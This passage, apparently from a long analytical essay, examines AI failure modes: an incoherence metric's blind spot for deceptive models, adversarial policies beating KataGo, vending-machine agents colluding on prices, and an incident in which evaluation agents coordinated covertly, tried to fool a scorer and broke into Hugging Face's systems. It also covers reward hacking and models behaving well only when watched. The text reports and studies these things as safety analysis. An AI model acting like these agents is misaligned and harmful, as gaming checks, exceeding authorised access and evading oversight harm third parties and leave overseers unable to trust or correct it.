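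They disagree most directly about deceptive models, which behave well until they have an opportunity to do otherwise. RobertM says that the paper basically assumes this possibility away. The author replied that such a model would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That holds only if the model acts on its hidden goal in most of the measured attempts. A model that behaves well in 99 attempts and pursues its hidden goal in the hundredth is the system in the last row of the table, with an incoherence of 0.99. If the model never pursues that goal during the tests, there is no error to divide into bias and variance.

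One reader defended the measure, arguing that a capable system with a wrong objective would know the best way to pursue it and would have little reason to vary its behavior, as with the CoinRun agent that always ran to the end of the level. Another objected that the best strategy in many games is partly random, so a skilled player would look incoherent.

A third reader thought the main result trivial, because harder tasks naturally cause more mistakes. But more mistakes do not necessarily mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. Suppose every step adds a constant drift of 0.01 and a random error of 0.1 in either direction. After *n* steps the squared bias is 0.0001*n*² and the variance is 0.01*n*, so the incoherence is 0.91 after 10 steps, 0.5 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000. In this example longer tasks make errors more consistent, so we can learn something about the models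 or the tasks from the opposite result in the experiments.

### Whether the experiments support the conclusion

A second critic on LessWrong argued that the experiments do not show which of the two it is. On many questions, a short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the answers, while a longer one can lead to any of them. Answers reached through long reasoning would then vary more because of how the questions are built, no matter who was answering. The critic accepts that length and incoherence are correlated but denies that this supports a conclusion about the models.

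The researchers' result on reasoning budgets gives this objection some support. If long reasoning itself made errors incoherent, larger budgets should have increased incoherence, but they mostly reduced it a little. It seems more likely that when a model runs into difficulty, it both reasons for longer and gives more varied answers. The objection applies less well to the synthetic optimizer, which has no answer options and whose incoherence also rose with every step.

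*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) accepts the basic finding but argues that a single number does not distinguish between three causes of error. A model may have read a safety instruction early on and lost track of it after thousands of words of other work. It may have failed to look for information it could have gotten by asking one question. Or it may have had all the information and made the wrong choice because its training left a gap in its values. Each cause needs a different remedy. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should help in the first case but not in the third.

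The post predicts that losing track accounts for most of the incoherence in long attempts, but it presents no experiment to confirm this. Two of its three causes can also produce bias without variance. A model that always resolves a conflict between two principles in the same wrong way adds only to bias, as does a model that never checks. These causes raise incoherence only if the model is sometimes right or is wrong in different ways.

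### Errors in newer models

Later studies of newer models use other measures, and several found that errors often repeat. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow paths in images and give a sequence of eight colours. Each model saw 300 images three times. When two runs failed on the same image, GPT-5.4 gave the same wrong sequence 46.5 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 59.7 percent of the time. Random mistakes would rarely match, because so many sequences are possible.

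Coding agents show something similar. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gave four models 50 tasks each and compared their fixes across repeated runs. GPT-5 consistently produced an invalid fix on 19 tasks, and Llama 4 on 33. Seven tasks misled at least three of the four models. The paper attributes this to traps in how the models interpreted the task. A model that misreads a bug report the same way each time errs consistently, but it may still be trying to fix the bug.

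In *MortarBench* (2026), models processed mortgage applications, and each question came with two different sets of documents. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to make an error on the second set after an error on the first as after a success. This ratio ranged from 3.0 for a Mistral model to 10.7 for a Gemini model. The study concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

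That conclusion is too strong for this measure, because the ratio also rises when some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model fails at random half the time on a fifth of the questions and 1 percent of the time on the rest. A second error is then 7.1 times as likely after a first one, which is more than the figure for GPT-5.5, even though every error is random. The model's error-incoherence would be 0.54. Someone could therefore describe the same results as mostly repeated errors or as mostly variance, depending on the measure.

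Inconsistency is still a useful warning sign of error. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as judges and found that the odds of an error were about eight times higher when a model's verdicts were inconsistent. Even so, 60 percent of the 2,014 errors occurred where the verdicts were highly consistent, presumably because there were many more consistent verdicts. Averaging repeated verdicts would not remove these errors, and the study found that combining different models does not detect them either, since the models tend to fail on the same items.

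The effect of a task's length also depends on what researchers count as an outcome. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) gave agents progressively longer tasks in simulated physical settings. The GPT-5 agents' success rate fell from 93 percent on the shortest tasks to 41, 26 and finally 7 percent. The spread between three runs was 6 percentage points at first, rose to 17 and 23, and returned to 6 on the longest tasks. An agent that almost always fails has consistent results when researchers record only success or failure. Even if it went wrong in a different way each time, a pass-or-fail score would count nearly all of its error as bias.

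### A controller that thrashes the same way every time

A thrashing robot controller is a good test of the measure because its errors can be perfectly consistent without serving any goal. The controller from the earlier worked example, with its gain of 1.5, contains no randomness. From a starting error of 0.1, it always ends up swinging between errors of 1.6 and −2.9, and its error after 20 steps is 1.6. The squared bias is therefore 2.56, and the variance and incoherence are both 0. By this measure, the controller resembles a system that competently pursues a wrong goal, although nothing in it aims at 1.6.

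The same would happen to a language model if its developers switched off the randomness in its choice of words and always gave it exactly the same text. In principle, it would repeat every wrong answer, so all its error would become bias, even though what it had learned would be unchanged.

The results change when the starting state varies. The table compares the thrashing controller with the earlier one that an engineer built to hold the error at 0.5. The earlier controller runs at its normal gain.

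| Starting error | Thrashing controller after 20 steps | Its incoherence | Controller with the wrong target | Its incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.05 | 1.6 or 2.9 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 or −0.1 | 1.6 or −1.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The measure separates the two controllers completely when the starting errors lie on both sides of zero, but barely when they all lie on one side. The result also depends on when the error is measured. Stopping the thrashing controller at a random moment late in its swing makes even identical runs end at either 1.6 or −2.9, which gives an incoherence of 0.92.

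Researchers who use the measure to look for wrong goals therefore need to vary the starting conditions, which Hägele and colleagues did to some extent. They varied the sample questions placed before each GPQA and MMLU question. In the synthetic task, the networks always chose the most likely next digit, so the variance could come only from the different starting points.

Varying the conditions can also make a system with a fixed goal look incoherent. Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example follows the green sign. The address is always at door 1, and testers put the sign on one of ten doors at random. The robot goes to each door in a tenth of the runs. If the testers score the doors like answers to a multiple-choice question, using squared differences, the robot's incoherence is 0.5. A robot that picks its door at random gets the same score. The testers could tell the two robots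 apart only by recording where the sign was in each run.

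## Whether the lesson carries over to larger AI systems

Few people who shared the robot videos were especially interested in walking controllers. Many took the clips as evidence about AI in general, and one could draw at least three conclusions from them.

| Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The robots attacked people or tried to escape. More capable AI systems will behave the same way. | The videos are a preview of hostile machines. |
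| The robots failed clumsily. Other AI systems fail in the same way, and a clumsy system can do little harm. | AI fails too clumsily for anyone to fear it. |
| A trained controller that worked on the floor thrashed in the air, a situation outside its training. | Training gives no guarantee outside its range. |

The New Atlas article on the factory clip touches on the first two. It opens with the image of a killer robot going rogue and suggests near the end that if a robot gets disoriented so easily, people may not have to worry about AI overlords "right away".

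The argument about hostile machines fails at its first premise, at least for DeREK, whose policy probably could not locate a strap or a person. Hostile machines might still appear for other reasons, but the video is not evidence that they will.

The argument about guarantees is sound if Liv's account is right, because one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee. It would hold even if he were wrong, since the robot arms and the CoinRun agent also failed outside their training. But it doesn't show how often a system will fail outside its range, or whether the failure will be clumsy or competent.

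The argument from clumsiness is harder to judge. It depends on how much larger AI systems have in common with a walking controller.

### How a walking controller differs from a language-model agent

The most useful comparison is with an agent built on a language model, which does tasks by sending commands to a computer and reading the results.

A walking controller practises on a few kinds of simulated ground, while a language model learns from an enormous amount of text and then practises on many kinds of tasks. The language model will seldom encounter anything as unfamiliar as hanging in the air was to DeREK's policy, so it should flail less often. However, varied training is also one of Koch and colleagues' conditions for goal misgeneralization, because it produces skills that still work in new situations. It also makes it harder to tell which situations fall outside the training range.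 An engineer at REK could have checked whether the simulation ever included a crane, but nobody can list all the combinations of circumstances that a language model has never encountered.

An agent also acts more slowly than a walking robot's controller, which acts fifty times a second and lets the robot fall over if it stops. An agent usually takes seconds or minutes over each step and can pause without harm, so a person or another program has time to check its next action. This makes the agent safer than the robot, provided that the check is made.

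An agent can also notice some of its own mistakes. It can reread its notes, run a test or respond to an error message, while the standard walking controller keeps no record of how well it is doing. An agent can write down a plan and change it when a step fails, while the controllers that Morgenstein describes react to a single moment. Both abilities make aimless thrashing less likely, but they make a wrong goal more dangerous, as with the planner that had a biased reward model.

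So the robots are equally poor evidence that larger systems will fail clumsily or that they will be competent and hostile. The comparison leaves open whether a highly skilled system can still be incompetent in some situations.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked it the way Gleave had attacked simulated humanoids, by training opponents to beat it.

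Their first opponent needed only 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early and then passing as well, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, this opponent lost all 1,000 games.

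The researchers then trained another opponent against the repaired program, using about 14 percent of KataGo's training computation. The new opponent lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games when the repaired program played without look-ahead.

KataGo normally looks ahead by exploring possible continuations. With 4,096 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players, but the original version still lost 97.3 percent of its games to the new opponent. With 10 million steps, about 2,400 times as many, it lost 72 percent of 50 games. That much search can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

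Both opponents were weak enough at Go that human amateurs beat them. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win.

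For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Planning and self-checking can help only to a limited extent with such errors. KataGo does both, but its search relies on the same network that misjudges rings, so looking further ahead often repeats the mistake.

This is a capability failure, although it looks nothing like thrashing. KataGo still picks moves by their estimated chance of winning, but the estimate is wrong. It plays very well in most respects until it loses the ring of stones.

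KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the trick was already under way. A version from May 2023, taking 32 search steps per move, lost none of its 50 games against the old opponent. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, using about half as much computation as in its original training. The retrained opponent still captured rings, in a slightly different way, and won 47 percent of 400 games when the new version took 4,096 steps per move and 17.5 percent of 40 games when it took 100,000.

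The defence made the attack require more resources, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make it impractical. But the defence, like the retraining of the four-legged ANYmal, mostly fixed the weakness that somebody had already demonstrated.

These results show that a system with superhuman skill can also make a beginner's blunder, but not that such weaknesses often matter in ordinary use. Go enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Finding them took an opponent trained for that purpose, whereas the people at REK apparently found DeREK's by accident.

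### Running a vending machine for a year

Language-model agents have gone wrong even without an opponent. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Each task is very simple, so the test mainly measures whether the agent can keep acting sensibly for a long time.

The agent often failed, and every model tested had some failed runs. An agent might misread a delivery schedule, forget an order, or get caught up in an irrelevant problem, and it rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory would probably not have prevented them.

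An agent's errors can compound, as they do in the thrashing controller, because the agent reads its own earlier messages. Rereading those messages does not help if the agent believes the errors in them.

Newer models do much better, even though the test has become harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a simulated year and adds difficulties such as adversarial suppliers. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* described a variant in which three models ran competing machines for a year and could email one another under pseudonyms. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

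The models in this competition made the news when they began to coordinate their prices, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A model that does this is keeping track of its business quite well, so the behaviour was not confusion. It is less clear whether the model has a wrong goal, because the test measures success in money. The models may have been pursuing the goal they were given by means that would be illegal for real competitors.

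Progress has not been steady, either. *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), by Andon Labs, the company that built the test, reports that this model did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The conclusion from the 2025 runs that agents break down during long tasks is out of date, but a new model may still be worse at them than an old one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data, which would prove it had succeeded. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate, and hundreds broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

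Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

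Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. OpenAI writes in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the required data without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to make cheating look legitimate, and some hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

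METR used AI tools to classify the motives that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack. The main motive was to understand or get access to the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents, and to find solutions or records of other attempts for about 30 percent. OpenAI's report instead describes agents that were looking for the solutions. The two accounts may differ mostly in emphasis, because 97 of the 100 agents expressed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records.

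The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had no check on how the agents obtained the data, so they could have received full marks by submitting it.

#### Why this was not flailing

The agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and built on one another's results. When one of them found a way into Hugging Face's systems, others stopped their own work. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours soon joined in. One prominent coordinator had others look for a link between Hugging Face and the machines that ran the test. They found none, and the coordinator apparently stopped pursuing the attack, though its run also ended soon afterwards.

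This resembles the test of moving the supposed target. The agents worked where they expected to find useful information, and they shifted their effort when their expectations changed. Random action would almost never produce several days of work like this.

The agents were also often incompetent. They raised false alarms, made confident predictions that turned out wrong, and often had no clear idea how the break-in would help them. Their central belief about the scorer was false, so they resemble the controller with the faulty sensor, which acted competently on a wrong reading. But correcting that belief would only have let the agents cheat sooner, whereas an accurate sensor would have made the controller do its job.

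The agents did real damage to a company's security, so the incident is strong evidence that AI can fail competently enough to be feared. It does not support the idea of hostile machines very well, because METR found that the agents were mostly trying to pass a test and help one another.

The slower loop did not protect Hugging Face during the attack of 11 to 13 July. There was plenty of time to intervene between actions, but nobody at OpenAI had noticed what its agents were doing. OpenAI found evidence of their involvement only on 20 July.

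#### What kind of failure it was

The agents overstepped their scope, and many knew it. METR quotes one that wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But this only identifies the boundary they crossed, not what they were trying to achieve.

Reward-seeking, the pursuit of a high score for its own sake, explains more. It fits both the agents' interest in the scorer and OpenAI's findings from the training runs behind these models. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common as training went on.

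The behaviour of several agents fits less well. They risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn something about the scorer. Many of them believed they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose, but METR also found agents that shared their discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate with each other might explain this.

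Whether this behavior counts as goal misgeneralization depends partly on how one describes what OpenAI wanted. The training reward was sometimes wrong, which points to reward hacking instead. Shah and colleagues also apply the term only when the system is capable of the intended goal, and no agent can solve an impossible task. But if the intended goal was to solve the task within the rules or else report that this could not be done, the agents were probably capable of it and pursued something else.

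The models most likely learned to cheat in training and carried the habit into a new setting, which also limits how much the lesson from DeREK explains. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", produced by impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. But according to METR, OpenAI has said that agents had already been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. DeREK's policy probably failed because its training had left something out, whereas these agents failed partly because of what their training had rewarded, which wider training of the same kind would not have fixed.

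The evidence has gaps. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools that sometimes made mistakes, and did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. It also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and for now the only account of what training rewarded comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine how such behaviour arises and whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

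OpenAI also reports that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If that is correct, the same trained model can be far more or less dangerous depending on how people set it up.

### Whether skill or good behaviour carries further

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system's capabilities or its alignment (its tendency to do what people intend) is more likely to survive a change of circumstances. Soares (2022) argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities generalize better. He expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose skills work far outside its training but whose good behaviour is too shallow to extend as far. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

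His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and the intelligence it produced now works in settings where no ancestor lived. The goal of leaving many descendants did not carry over in the same way, since people understand reproduction and still invent contraceptives.

One reason for the difference is that an agent with a false belief about how a machine works will see its plan fail, in a familiar setting or a new one, and can then correct the belief. Nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal, because a plan for it can succeed. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* adds that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns in training, which helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps acting in line with human values. On this view, the danger is that a system may understand what its supervisors want and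 still not act accordingly.

Beren Millidge takes the opposite position in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*. He argues that it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about. People also write about their values constantly, so a language model learns a detailed understanding of them from ordinary text. Acting effectively for a long time in a complicated world is much harder to learn, as the struggles of AI agents show. The early runs of *Vending-Bench* illustrate this difficulty.

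The two sides are partly talking about different things, since Millidge's reasons mostly concern whether a system can recognise what people value, while Soares worries about what the system will do. A review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how closely people will supervise them. That seems plausible, because people who check most of what a system does can correct bad behaviour in new situations as it appears, but they have fewer chances to do so if the system works alone for days. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

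The break-in at Hugging Face only partly supports Soares. The agents' skills worked in a situation that nobody had planned for, and their restraint mostly failed. But their understanding of the rules also carried over, as Millidge would expect. Many wrote that the attack was out of scope, so the failure was in following a rule they already knew.

Some agents still showed restraint. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but first asked the other agents for their consent and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be manipulation. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, notes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, despite their efforts to fool the scorer.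 However, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

The case is a seriously flawed test of Soares's claim. Showing that good behaviour fails to generalize would require models that had reliably learned it in training. These models had sometimes earned rewards for cheating, so the incident may show bad behaviour generalizing well.

Andon Labs' results with Opus 4.8 suggest that capability and alignment can also change separately from one model to the next. The model did poorly with the vending machine, but Andon Labs found it better aligned than earlier Claude models. Andon Labs also described it as "scared of getting caught". If it behaved well mainly because it expected to be watched, it might not behave well when it believed nobody was watching.

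KataGo is an example of skill failing before the objective. It misjudged the ring positions, though its objective there was still to win the game. The example doesn't fit either side's general rule very neatly, because the objective in Go is so simple that little can go wrong with it.
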